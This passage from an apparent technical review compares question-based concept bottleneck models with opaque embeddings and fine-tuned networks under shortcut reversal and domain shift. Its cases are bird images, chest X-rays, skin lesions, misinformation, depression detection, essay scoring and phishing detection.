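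## What happens when a shortcut is built into the training images and then reversed?

Researchers can study a shortcut most easily when they put it into the data themselves, because they then know what it is, how well it predicts the label in training and which test images contradict it. Koh and colleagues did this in 2020 with photographs of birds. Later teams used chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions and included a linear probe, so their results show how question features and a frozen embedding respond to the same reversal.

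### Birds on new backgrounds

TravelingBirds uses 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Koh and colleagues cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new scene. In training, each species had its own type of scene, so all the robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled which scene went with which species, so the robins might all appear on grassy plains. A network that had learned to identify species by their scenes would name the wrong species.

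| Error in naming the species | Ordinary photographs | TravelingBirds, shuffled scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network (fine-tuned) | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The joint bottleneck learns the attributes and the species together, while the independent one fits its readout to the true attributes. The accuracy gap between the fine-tuned network and the joint bottleneck goes from +2.4 to −14.5 points, and the gap for the independent bottleneck goes from +6.5 to −14.5. Koh and colleagues trained separate models for the two columns, so the first column is only a stand-in for an in-distribution score. The fine-tuned network would probably have a larger lead on pasted birds in their usual scenes, because the scene alone identifies the species.

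The bottlenecks do better because species share attributes. Suppose that in the training images cuckoos always appear in front of a forest path and no other species does. The correlation between "forest path" and "cuckoo" is then 1. If 40 of the 200 species, including cuckoos, have black wings, and all species are equally common, the correlation between "forest path" and "black wing" is only 0.14. Black wings appear in front of 40 types of scene, so the scene is a poor guide to wing color.

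A network could still work out every attribute from the background alone if it recognised all 200 types of scene, because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, by majority vote. It would have to memorise a list of 40 scenes for "black wing", which is presumably harder than learning what a black wing looks like. The independent bottleneck may still use the background to some extent, since it gets 3.4% of the attributes wrong on ordinary photographs and 7.2% on TravelingBirds, or about four and eight wrong answers per bird. Pasted images may also be harder to read, which would raise the error rate too.

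Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and say the result depends on the label being more strongly correlated with the artefacts in the training data than the concepts are. This condition explains their caution, mentioned earlier, about arbitrary sets of concepts. A question whose answer is yes for only one species would be as strongly correlated with the background as the species itself.

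### KnoBo: questions from medical documents

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built KnoBo ("knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks"), a question-based model for medical images. A search engine looks up the disease names in 5.5 million medical articles, and GPT-4 turns the retrieved passages into the model's yes/no questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" Each new question then serves as a search query for more passages. GPT-4's instructions require questions that a person could answer from the image alone, and forbid naming the disease. The final set has 150 questions for X-rays and 150 for skin lesions.

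The answerer learns from separate data, which for X-rays are images from another hospital collection and doctors' reports on them. For each question, a language model reads 2,000 reports and notes whether the answer is yes. A logistic regression then learns to predict that answer from a frozen embedding of the image. No such reports exist for skin lesions, so Yang and colleagues used GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, to describe 56,590 pictures.

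A linear readout predicts the disease from the 150 probabilities. Its training includes a penalty based on medical knowledge. A language model fills in a table with +1 or −1 for each pair of a label and a question, depending on whether a yes should count for or against that label. The penalty is

(1/(N·K)) Σ |tanh(w) − w_prior|

where N is the number of labels, K the number of questions, w a weight of the readout and w_prior its entry in the table. The function tanh squeezes every weight into the range from −1 to 1. If the table has +1, a weight of +2 adds 0.04 to the sum, a weight of 0 adds 1 and a weight of −2 adds 1.96. The penalty therefore discourages the readout from ignoring a question as well as from using it backwards. A linear probe can't have such a penalty, because nobody knows which sign dimension 412 of an embedding should have.

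The linear probe in this study uses the same kind of encoder as the answerer, trained on the same images and texts, so it gives the cleanest comparison with an opaque embedding. Both models start from similar information about each image. They differ in whether that information passes through the questions and in what outside knowledge the readout receives.

### Ten reversed tests

Each of the ten tests has two labels and one shortcut. In the X-ray test where sex is the shortcut, for example, the labels are atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung). In training, all patients with one condition are men and all with the other are women. In the OOD test, the pairing is reversed. A model that recognised only the patient's sex would score 100% on ID and 0% on OOD, and one that guessed would score 50% on both.

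Yang and colleagues also used ten data sets with random splits and no deliberate shortcut. They selected every model by its accuracy on in-distribution validation data, so neither approach gained an advantage from seeing the reversed images.

| Average accuracy (%) | Linear probe | KnoBo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, ID | 95.2 | 89.7 | +5.5 |
| X-rays, shortcut reversed | 30.7 | 58.8 | −28.1 |
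| X-rays, ordinary data sets | 73.8 | 73.1 | +0.7 |
| Skin lesions, ID | 91.9 | 86.0 | +5.9 |
| Skin lesions, shortcut reversed | 52.1 | 70.5 | −18.4 |
| Skin lesions, ordinary data sets | 82.8 | 78.1 | +4.7 |

The published average for skin lesions is 70.5, but the five individual results average 71.9, which would make the gap −19.8.

For both kinds of image, question-based features score between five and six points below opaque embeddings on ID data. On X-rays, most of this gap seems to come from the shortcut, since it almost vanishes on ordinary data. On skin lesions, the gap is nearly as large on ordinary data, so using questions seems to lower performance there even without the shortcut. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model that answers the questions, which learned from machine-written descriptions instead of doctors' reports. The comparison with ordinary data is rough in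 both cases, because those data sets involve different diseases and often more than two labels.

The small X-ray gap on ordinary data is also an average of results that favor different models. The probe leads by 6.9 points on a set of Covid images, while KnoBo leads by 3.4 points on the seven-label VinDr-CXR set. The probe's lead is much better established because the Covid set has 2,114 test images and VinDr-CXR has only 175.

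The individual reversed tests vary even more:

| Shortcut | Probe, ID | KnoBo, ID | Probe, reversed | KnoBo, reversed | Gap, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray: sex | 94.2 | 88.6 | 46.7 | 78.6 | −31.9 |
| X-ray: age | 95.0 | 88.8 | 11.4 | 38.8 | −27.4 |
| X-ray: standing or lying | 99.3 | 95.7 | 17.0 | 45.3 | −28.3 |
| X-ray: race | 87.8 | 84.0 | 71.4 | 79.0 | −7.6 |
| X-ray: source collection | 99.6 | 91.6 | 6.8 | 52.3 | −45.5 |
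| Skin: sex | 86.0 | 84.0 | 69.7 | 79.7 | −10.0 |
| Skin: age | 92.7 | 88.0 | 60.7 | 67.7 | −7.0 |
| Skin: head or limb | 90.2 | 80.7 | 37.2 | 58.8 | −21.6 |
| Skin: skin colour | 90.8 | 89.2 | 65.8 | 75.8 | −10.0 |
| Skin: hospital | 100.0 | 88.2 | 27.1 | 77.5 | −50.4 |

KnoBo beats the probe in all ten tests, by an average of 24 points. Treating each test as one observation gives a 95% interval of about 13 to 35 points. This interval is probably too narrow, because several tests share image collections and all the models depend on the same pretraining data.

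The reversal is largest where the images come from two hospitals or two collections, and the probe's in-distribution accuracy there is close to 100%. The same probe reaches only 68.4% when it distinguishes six conditions on ordinary X-rays from one of these collections, so a near-perfect score on two of those conditions suggests that it is using something other than the disease.

### Where KnoBo fails

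On three of the five X-ray tests, guessing would do about as well as KnoBo or better. KnoBo's 38.8% on the age test is clearly below chance with 500 test images. Its 45.3% on the test of standing or lying patients comes from only 300 images and is compatible with 50%, as is its 52.3% on the source collection test. The reversed shortcut hurts KnoBo less than it hurts the probe on these tests, but KnoBo is still too inaccurate to use.

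A model that ignored the shortcut would have similar ID and OOD scores. KnoBo loses an average of 31 points on X-rays, so the shortcut must be affecting its predictions. It could enter through the answers, as leakage, or through the readout, even if every answer is correct. In the age test, the training images without findings come from patients aged 30 or under, and those with findings come from patients aged 60 or over. Any question whose answer changes with age helps separate the two groups, and the readout cannot distinguish ageing from disease. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) similarly warns that a concept model that ignores how diseases produce visible findings may learn spurious links between concepts and labels, particularly from biased medical data.

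KnoBo's penalty on the weights can only correct links that have the wrong sign. If a finding is more common in older people and also indicates disease, the table has +1 for it, and the penalty doesn't stop the readout from using it as a marker of age.

### What produces the advantage

Unlike the linear probe, KnoBo uses a question set from outside the training data, answerers trained on other images, a narrow bottleneck and a penalty on the weights. Yang and colleagues compared it with other models that have only some of these parts. The last two rows of the table come from the ablations in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, which remove one part of KnoBo at a time.

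| Accuracy (%) | X-ray, ID | X-ray, reversed | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, ID | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network (ViT-L/14) | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| PCBM-h | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| LaBo | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| LSL | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
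| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| KnoBo without trained answerers | 87.8 | 51.5 | 70.1 | 83.7 | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| KnoBo without the weight penalty | 91.6 | 48.1 | 73.6 | 86.5 | 69.1 | 78.4 |

The abstract of the KnoBo paper reports an improvement of 32.4 points on the reversed tests, measured against the fine-tuned network. Against the linear probe, the improvement is about 23 points. Fine-tuning gives the network more freedom to fit the shortcut. On the test that mixes two X-ray collections, the fine-tuned network's accuracy falls from 99.9% to 0.1%, so it had learned to recognise the collection and almost nothing else.

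PCBM-h uses the same 150 questions as KnoBo and adds a second predictor that works directly from the embedding to capture what the questions miss. Its average scores on the reversed tests are within 0.1 points of the probe's. The second predictor has access to the shortcut, which explains the label almost perfectly in training, so the model can fit the training labels with little use of the questions. Adding an opaque part can therefore make a question-based model as fragile as the probe.

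LaBo, a pure concept model, uses a language model to propose concepts, then selects the ones that work best on each task's training data. Like pruning on ID data, this selection favours concepts that happen to track a shortcut. LaBo is 4 points better than the probe on reversed X-rays and slightly worse on reversed skin lesions. On the test with two hospitals, its accuracy is 8.6%, against 27.1% for the probe. The selection may not be the only reason for these results, because LaBo also lacks trained answerers and scores each concept by how similar its text is to the image. But KnoBo without trained answerers scores concepts the same way and reaches 51.5% on reversed X-rays.

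The most informative comparison is with LSL, which fine-tunes the encoder on the same images and concept labels that KnoBo's answerers learned from, then fits a linear probe to the new embedding. LSL has no bottleneck and no readable features, yet on X-rays it recovers 24 of the 28 points by which KnoBo beats the ordinary probe. On the age test it scores 53.8%, compared with KnoBo's 38.8%. Most of KnoBo's advantage on X-rays could therefore come from what the model learned about relevant findings, and little of it from readability. On skin lesions, LSL recovers only 7 of the 18 points, so the bottleneck seems to contribute more there. LSL's robustness comes with lower accuracy on ordinary X-rays, where it scores 6.8 points below the ordinary probe.

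Three of the five X-ray tests require the model to distinguish atelectasis, a collapse of the lung, from effusion. Despite the rule against naming the disease, KnoBo's questions include "Is there lung collapse?", which is almost the same as asking about atelectasis. The extra data may help because the answerer for that question learned from reports in which the shortcut did not determine who had which condition. The linear probe has to learn the same distinction from training images in which the shortcut and the condition are completely confounded.

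Removing the weight penalty cuts KnoBo's lead over the probe from 28 points to 17 on reversed X-rays, but it cuts the 18-point lead on skin lesions by only 1.4 points. The penalty slightly lowers in-distribution accuracy in both cases. The trained answerers matter less under the reversal than on ordinary skin images, where removing them lowers accuracy by nearly 8 points.

The documents make little difference. When GPT-4 wrote the questions without documents, the average of ID and reversed accuracy on X-rays was 72.9%, compared with 74.3% for the full collection of articles and 72.0% for medical textbooks. On skin lesions, the version without documents did as well as the best of the others. Two medical students rated samples of the questions from 1 to 4, giving high scores for relevance (3.7 or more for nearly every source) but lower scores, between 2.7 and 3.3, for whether the questions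 could be checked in the image.

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of features, randomly choosing equal numbers of questions for KnoBo and embedding dimensions for the probe. KnoBo did better at every size, and they conclude that concept scores are better features than opaque ones. But this comparison favours the questions, because each question is meant to be useful alone, while an embedding spreads its information over all its dimensions. A compressed version of the whole embedding would have been a fairer baseline than a random subset of its dimensions.

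### An earlier study on chest X-rays

Yang and colleagues mention a concurrent study whose concept model did well on OOD X-rays but lost a great deal of ID accuracy. The study is *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023). They asked GPT-4 for visual signs of each disease, such as "enlarged cardiac silhouette", and used BioViL, a network trained on X-rays and reports, to measure how similar each phrase was to the image. A linear readout then predicted the disease from at most a few dozen similarity scores. The linear probe used BioViL's image embedding, so the opaque and readable features again came from the same network.

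Three of their tests reverse a shortcut. One uses sex and the same two conditions as KnoBo's test. In another, the normal training X-rays come from patients aged 16 or younger and the abnormal ones from patients aged 70 or older. The third is the same as the second, except that 10% of the training images in each class break the pattern. The fourth test involves distinguishing Covid from other pneumonia, and the pneumonia images come from one medical system in training and another at test time.

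| Accuracy on changed data (%) | Linear probe | Concept scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex reversed | 71.6 | 79.6 | −8.0 |
| Age reversed | 9.4 | 50.7 | −41.3 |
| Age reversed, 10% exceptions in training | 13.7 | 53.4 | −39.7 |
| New source of pneumonia images | 51.1 | 62.4 | −11.3 |

The results agree with KnoBo's in direction, but the size of the gap differs. On the sex test, the question-based model scores 79.6% and the probe 71.6% in one study, a gap of −8 points. In the other study, they score 78.6% and 46.7%, a gap of −32 points. The choice of embedding is a likely reason for the difference, although the details of training also differ.

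Yan and colleagues also tested a concept model with an added opaque part, similar to PCBM-h. It scored 13.7% on the age test, much closer to the probe's score than to the pure concept model's. The same failure appeared in KnoBo's comparison, which used a different encoder.

On the age test, the concept model is right half the time, no better than guessing. The shortcut no longer pushes it toward wrong answers, but the model can't tell normal from abnormal lungs. Its accuracy also depends on the wording of the concepts, and this result comes from the best of five concept sets. Accuracy was 44.8% with phrases written by radiologists and 38.5% with concepts that GPT-4 extracted from 100 clinical reports. On the sex test, all five sets were within one percentage point of each other.

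The severe loss of ID accuracy is harder to find. On four ordinary data sets, the concept model is between 0.4 points worse and 1.8 points better than the probe. Yan and colleagues suspect that even these data sets contain hidden shortcuts, which would explain why the concept model sometimes does better. For the data with a deliberate shortcut, they plot ID accuracy during training for the age test, where the probe and the fine-tuned network come close to 100%. A concept model that ignores age has to score lower, so some loss of ID accuracy on these data is a consequence of robustness.

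### How much a reversed test exaggerates

Few real changes turn a shortcut around completely. Fortunately, the scores from a reversed test also show what would happen under a milder change. In KnoBo's ID data the shortcut is right for every image, and in the reversed data it is wrong for every image. If a new data set mixes the two, with a share s of images for which the shortcut is right, then the accuracy of any fixed model on it is

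s × ID accuracy + (1 − s) × reversed accuracy

The same holds for the gap.

| How often the shortcut is right in new data | Gap on X-rays | Gap on skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (as in training) | +5.5 | +5.9 |
| 90% | +2.1 | +3.5 |
| 75% | −2.9 | −0.2 |
| 50% (uninformative) | −11.3 | −6.3 |
| 0% (reversed) | −28.1 | −18.4 |

The linear probe outperforms the question-based features on X-rays when the shortcut is right in more than about 84% of the new images, and on skin lesions when it is right in more than about 76%. If the shortcut becomes uninformative rather than reversed, the question-based features still clearly do better, but by less than half the gap in the reversed test. These figures are averages over quite different shortcuts. For race in X-rays, the probe would be ahead when the shortcut is right in more than 67% of the new images.

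The calculation removes only one exaggeration, because the readouts were still trained on data in which the shortcut never fails. Real data usually contain exceptions that a readout could learn from. For example, a hospital whose sick patients are mostly older will also see some sick young people. In the third test by Yan and colleagues, including 10% exceptions raised the probe's accuracy by only 4 points and hardly changed the gap. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time is still a stronger signal than most findings on an X-ray, so a readout that minimises its training error will still rely on it. The contrast between children and people over 70 is also extreme, and exceptions might weaken a readout's reliance on a subtler shortcut sooner.

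The pneumonia test is closer to an ordinary change of source, since nobody deliberately reversed the shortcut. The training images of pneumonia came from children aged one to five, and the test images came from a general hospital collection. A probe that had learned to label small chests pneumonia and large ones Covid would label nearly every test image Covid and be right half the time; the tested probe was right 51.1% of the time. The gap of −11.3 points happens to equal KnoBo's estimate for an uninformative X-ray shortcut.

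Reversed tests also leave out the change in image appearance that comes with a natural change of hospital, such as the one in the Camelyon17 tissue images. They change which patients have which label, but the images come from the same collections as in training, so the OOD test introduces no new scanner or staining method. When the appearance does change, the answers in the question-based model may become less accurate. A reversed test magnifies the damage that shortcuts do to the embedding but barely tests this source of error.

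## What happens when text comes from a new source?

When a classifier trained on political news is applied to celebrity gossip, the language is unfamiliar and some shortcuts no longer work. Studies that train on one collection of texts and test on another cover both changes, unlike the reversed image tests. But researchers did not deliberately add the shortcuts in these collections, so the strength of those shortcuts is unknown.

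### Misinformation: 19 questions and no labels

Journalists judge an unfamiliar article partly by how it is written, such as whether it cites documents and whether the headline matches the text. *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2023) turns 19 such "credibility signals" into questions. A 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMa 2 answers them one at a time with yes, no or unsure, and a yes always counts against the article.

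Their method, PASTEL, never uses the true labels of the training articles. It combines the answers by *weak supervision*, which estimates how much to trust each question from the pattern of answers alone. A statistical model treats the label of every article as unknown and chooses the weights w that make the observed answers most likely:

ŵ = argmin over w of −log Σ_Y p_w(Λ, Y)

where Λ is the table of answers and the sum runs over all possible labels Y. This can work because accurate questions agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. In the simplest case, question j is right with probability p_j for both labels and the errors are independent. If A₁₂ is the share of articles on which questions 1 and 2 agree, then

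2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Suppose questions 1 and 2 agree on 74% of articles, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. We can therefore calculate, without labeling any articles, that question 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for question 2 and 70% for question 3.

The agreement rates would be the same if the three questions were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The method therefore has to assume that most questions beat guessing, which the wording justifies because every yes counts against the article. It estimates whatever the answers have in common, so if the questions mostly pick up a tabloid style, the unknown variable will be tabloid style rather than falsehood. The full model also allows for correlated questions, so that two near-duplicates aren't counted as independent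 evidence.

The main opaque baseline is RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, fine-tuned on labelled articles. Two of the four collections cover politics (PolitiFact and FakeNewsAMT) and two cover celebrities (GossipCop and Celebrity). The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The F1 for a class is high only if the model finds most of the articles in that class and is usually right when it assigns an article to that class.

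| Macro-F1, same collection | PolitiFact | FakeNewsAMT | GossipCop | Celebrity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| PASTEL | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| LLaMa 2, asked directly | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

The abstract's figure of 86.7% for PASTEL's performance relative to the supervised model is the average of the four ratios to RoBERTa. The absolute in-distribution gap is +0.11 against RoBERTa and zero against BERT.

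For the transfer test, the team trained both models on each collection and tested them on the other three. They report mean scores of 0.75 for PASTEL and 0.46 for RoBERTa, a 63% advantage for PASTEL. But the twelve individual scores for each model average 0.74 and 0.47, which makes the advantage 57% and the OOD gap −0.27. PASTEL's score falls by about 0.03 when the training collection changes, and RoBERTa's falls by 0.42.

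| Macro-F1, new collection | RoBERTa | PASTEL |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject (politics to politics, or celebrities to celebrities) | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Celebrities to politics | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Politics to celebrities | 0.29 | 0.74 |

After training on political articles, RoBERTa scores only 0.25 and 0.21 on GossipCop, where 22% of the stories are misinformation. Labeling every story as misinformation would score 0.18, and labeling none as misinformation would score 0.44, so RoBERTa probably flagged nearly everything. It may still have ranked false stories above true ones, in which case a different cut-off would recover some of the loss. AUROC would show whether it did, because it measures ranking and doesn't depend on a cut-off.

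FakeNewsAMT also shows why an ID gap can mislead. Crowd workers wrote its false articles as deceptive versions of real ones. RoBERTa trained on FakeNewsAMT scores 0.97 on that collection but between 0.21 and 0.40 on the others. Much of its ID lead over PASTEL there presumably comes from the way the crowd workers write, which doesn't help on other collections.

Leite and colleagues also tested each signal separately for an association with misinformation. Twelve of the 19 have a statistically significant association in all four collections, including missing citations, misleading headlines, sensationalism and spelling mistakes. Polarising language and bias are significant in both political collections but not in both celebrity collections. Informal tone, personal opinion and claims about causes show the opposite pattern, so a question can stop being informative when the subject changes. Insults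 are significant in one collection of each kind, and calls to action only in GossipCop. GossipCop has 17,520 articles while the others have between 480 and 691, so even a weak association is significant in GossipCop. Significant associations can also differ in strength between collections, so the twelve are not necessarily stable signals.

One of the twelve features is whether other reputable outlets failed to report the story. The prompt contains only the article, so the language model's answer must be a guess or come from its pretraining data, which may include the story. Memorization could partly explain PASTEL's stability, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same model scores only 0.57 when prompted directly.

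PASTEL misses about a third of the misinformation. The false articles it catches contain an average of 7.6 of the 19 signals, compared with 0.9 in the ones it misses. The questions are about how an article is written, so a false story in sober prose with plausible citations will usually go undetected, whatever collection it comes from.

### Depression: how tightly should the questions constrain the model?

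The PHQ-9 is a questionnaire that doctors use to screen for depression. It asks how often a patient has had nine kinds of symptoms, such as low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of self-harm. Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, used it to predict from people's Reddit posts whether they were depressed. They varied how strictly the model had to rely on the nine symptoms, which makes the study unusually informative about the effect of this bottleneck.

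The answerer consists of nine small networks, one per symptom, which read each post through BERT's embeddings. To train them, the team searched posts from 127 mental health forums and an existing data set for phrases such as "can't sleep", then filtered out posts in which the phrase was negated, hypothetical or about someone else. The readout is a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for patterns across consecutive posts. It is trained on users labelled as depressed or not, while the symptom networks stay frozen. The opaque baseline feeds BERT's embeddings directly to the same kind of readout. This readout is much more flexible than a linear probe, so the comparison doesn't test a simple readout on a frozen embedding.

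All three data sets come from Reddit. In RSDD and eRisk, the depressed users are people who mentioned a diagnosis, but RSDD leaves out posts from mental health forums and eRisk keeps them. In TRT, the depressed users are members of a depression forum and the others come from AskReddit, a general question forum. The table averages the three tests within a data set and, separately, the six transfers between data sets. F1 is for the depressed group only.

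| What the readout receives for each post | AUROC, same data set | AUROC, new data set | F1, same data set | F1, new data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of matching phrases | – | – | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Nine yes/no phrase matches | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Nine symptom scores | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Internal vectors of the nine symptom networks | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Nine symptom scores and one free feature | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
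| BERT embeddings, no symptoms | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

Looser constraints give higher AUROC on familiar data, but moderately constrained versions do best on new data. Phrase matching loses almost nothing under transfer, but its AUROC starts so low that it stays below BERT's. As described earlier, a model can have a small drop without being useful. With symptom scores, the AUROC gap goes from +0.05 on familiar data to −0.03 on new data.

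The free feature is a single extra number per post that the model can learn from the depression labels. Adding it brings the ID score close to BERT's but removes the AUROC advantage over BERT on new data. After training on TRT, this version reaches only 0.59 on RSDD, below BERT's 0.66 and the 0.78 of the symptom scores alone. One number per post was enough to cause the same failure seen on X-rays in both concept models with an added opaque part, where that part had access to a whole embedding.

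The symptom scores' average lead of 0.03 in AUROC comes from two of the six transfers. They lead BERT by 0.12 from TRT to RSDD and by 0.07 from eRisk to TRT. BERT leads by 0.04 from RSDD to eRisk, and the difference is at most 0.01 in the other three. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that TRT contains strong shortcuts because its control users come from AskReddit, so topic and style alone may separate the groups. In one example, BERT relied mainly on a depressed user's worries about life after college, while the symptom model relied on posts about hopelessness and low self-esteem.

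The advantage of question-based features looks larger in F1 than in AUROC. When the models are trained on TRT and tested on eRisk, BERT has an F1 of 0.15 and the symptom scores have 0.41, but their AUROCs are 0.84 and 0.85. BERT ranks the new users almost as well, and most of its loss in F1 comes from a cut-off that suits TRT and not eRisk. A handful of labelled eRisk users might be enough to correct it. A poorly suited cut-off could also explain RoBERTa's very low scores on celebrity news.

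The team reports that the version with internal vectors has a significantly higher F1 than BERT in five of the six transfers and is never significantly worse. These tests compare repeated training runs, so they provide little evidence about performance on a fourth data set. The vectors are not strictly question features, because a person knows which symptom each one belongs to but not what its individual numbers mean. Each vector also has plenty of room to carry information beyond its symptom, a problem known as leakage.

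On posts that people labelled by hand, the F1 of the answers ranges from 0.54 for loss of interest to 0.87 for eating problems. A remark about losing interest in a former partner, for example, is easily mistaken for a symptom. Loss of interest is still one of the most useful features, since removing it lowers the F1 of depression detection by 0.13. Better answers to that question might therefore improve the model considerably.

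The symptom networks also had training data that BERT lacked. When they are trained without the posts from mental health forums, their F1 falls by nearly 0.23. TRT's depressed users come from such a forum, so the networks had probably seen very similar text, although without depression labels. As in the X-ray experiments, some of the advantage could come from this additional data rather than the bottleneck. A baseline that trains BERT on the symptom posts and then drops the bottleneck would separate the two explanations. Other researchers have retrained BERT using symptom-based behavioural tests, which is a step towards this baseline.

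### Essays: new tasks and new rubrics

Teachers grade essays with a rubric that describes each level of performance. In *TRATES*, Eltanbouly, Albatarni and Elsayed (2025) used a language model to turn each rubric into a set of questions, then used the same model to answer each question for every essay as "high", "medium" or "low". A small neural network then predicted the grade for one trait, such as organisation or word choice. They tried three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

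The new source here is a writing task not seen in training. The researchers trained on seven of the eight tasks in ASAP, a standard collection of school essays, and tested on the eighth, repeating this for each task. They also used ELLIPSE, which contains essays by learners of English on 44 tasks. They measured agreement between predicted and human grades with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. QWK penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

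The opaque baseline is ProTACT, which Do, Kim and Lee (2023) presented in *Prompt- and Trait Relation-aware Cross-prompt Essay Trait Scoring*. It is a trained neural network, not a frozen embedding. It learns to represent an essay in relation to its task and also uses a measure of how well the essay keeps to the topic. The version for ELLIPSE lacked this measure.

| Agreement with human grades on unseen tasks (QWK) | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
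|---|---|---|
| ProTACT | 0.575 | 0.35 |
| Starling, a 7B language model, grading directly | 0.270 | 0.24 |
| Answers from Starling only | 0.405 | 0.39 |
| Generic features and task information only | – | 0.46 |
| Full TRATES (both) | 0.595 | 0.53 |

With the questions alone, the gap on ASAP is +0.17. Gemma, the best of the three language models, narrows it to +0.10 with a score of 0.472. The questions score clearly below a trained network even though the test tasks are new. On ELLIPSE, the gap is −0.04, slightly in the questions' favor. ProTACT's score seems to have dropped more from ASAP to ELLIPSE than the questions' score did, perhaps because ProTACT's features were designed on ASAP. All of these scores are out-of-distribution, so they don't show whether the gap narrowed or widened relative to familiar tasks.

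Full TRATES beats ProTACT on both collections, but it also uses properties of the essay, such as length, punctuation and readability, and facts about the task, such as the students' grade level. People can understand these features too, but most are counts, not answers to questions. On ELLIPSE, these features alone perform better than the questions alone.

The questions still help, since removing them from full TRATES on ASAP lowers QWK by 0.076, the largest drop for any group of features. The average trait has 18 questions, compared with 81 generic features in five groups. The groups probably overlap, so removing one at a time understates what they contribute together. More questions don't guarantee a better model. Llama generated about 20 questions per trait and scored 0.350, while Gemma generated about nine and scored 0.472.

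Li and Ng (2026) observe in *Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits* that few studies analyse what makes the best of these systems work, so it is hard to say more about why they transfer.

A new rubric is harder to handle than a new task because it changes the relation between the answers and the grade, as the change of jury described earlier did. A readout with fixed weights would still grade by the old rubric.

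Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Change*, gave the model the text of the new rubric instead. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 500 essays with grades for six rubrics, holding out two rubrics for testing each time. They also defined six traits meant to matter under any rubric, such as how clearly the essay states its main claim and whether it considers other viewpoints. GPT-4.1 rated every essay on each trait, using a three-level scale. Some models received these ratings as input, while others learned to predict them along with the grade. All the models also read the essay, so the traits supplement the essay text and are not a bottleneck.

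The hardest test combines new rubrics with new essays. In the easier test, the model has seen the test essays with human grades for the other rubrics. The measure is macro-F1 over five grades.

| Macro-F1 on unseen rubrics | New essays | Essays with known grades for other rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama, no traits | 0.353 | 0.431 |
| Trait ratings as input | 0.367 | 0.433 |
| Model also predicts the trait ratings | 0.403 | 0.415 |
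| Llama, prompted directly | 0.222 | – |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted directly | 0.410 | – |
| GPT-5, prompted directly | 0.450 | – |

Predicting the traits improves the score on new essays by 0.05, with a p-value of 0.006. This was the best of four ways to use the traits, but the result would remain significant after correcting for four attempts. Two of the others added a written observation for each rating, and both scored slightly below the model without traits. When the model's examples include the test essays with other grades, the traits no longer help consistently, so they seem to make up for missing examples.

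Prompted directly, GPT-5 beats every fine-tuned model in the table, and GPT-5-mini matches the best of them on new essays. The GPT models are different and probably much stronger, so the comparison doesn't show that direct grading is better than grading through traits. The abstract's claim that a fine-tuned model beats GPT-5-mini by 2.1 points refers to its score of 0.431, achieved without traits and with known grades for the test essays.

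### Phishing: persuasion in messages written by language models

Spear-phishing emails are fraudulent messages aimed at a particular person. In *Prompted Contextual Vectors for Spear-Phishing Detection*, Nahmias, Engelberg and colleagues (2024) asked several language models hand-written questions about the use of persuasion in each email and represented the email as a vector of the answers. They trained a classifier on traditional phishing and harmless emails and reported an F1 of 91% on spear-phishing emails written by language models.

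Persuasion is plausibly a stable signal of phishing, because a fraudster still has to get the recipient to click. Clumsy wording gives away many older phishing emails, but language models can easily remove it. Honest advertisers and fundraisers also use persuasion, so the F1 score depends on which harmless emails are in the test set.

The 91% also doesn't show a performance gap unless we can compare it with an opaque embedding's score on the same emails. If an embedding classifier also reached 91%, the result would show only that these emails are fairly easy to recognise.

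### How much of the advantage comes from less fitting?

The largest reversal in these studies occurs where the two models differ most in how much they learned from the source data. RoBERTa adjusted all its weights to fit the labels of one collection of articles, while PASTEL used no labels. A model that doesn't train on labels cannot learn a shortcut from them, whether or not it uses a list of questions.

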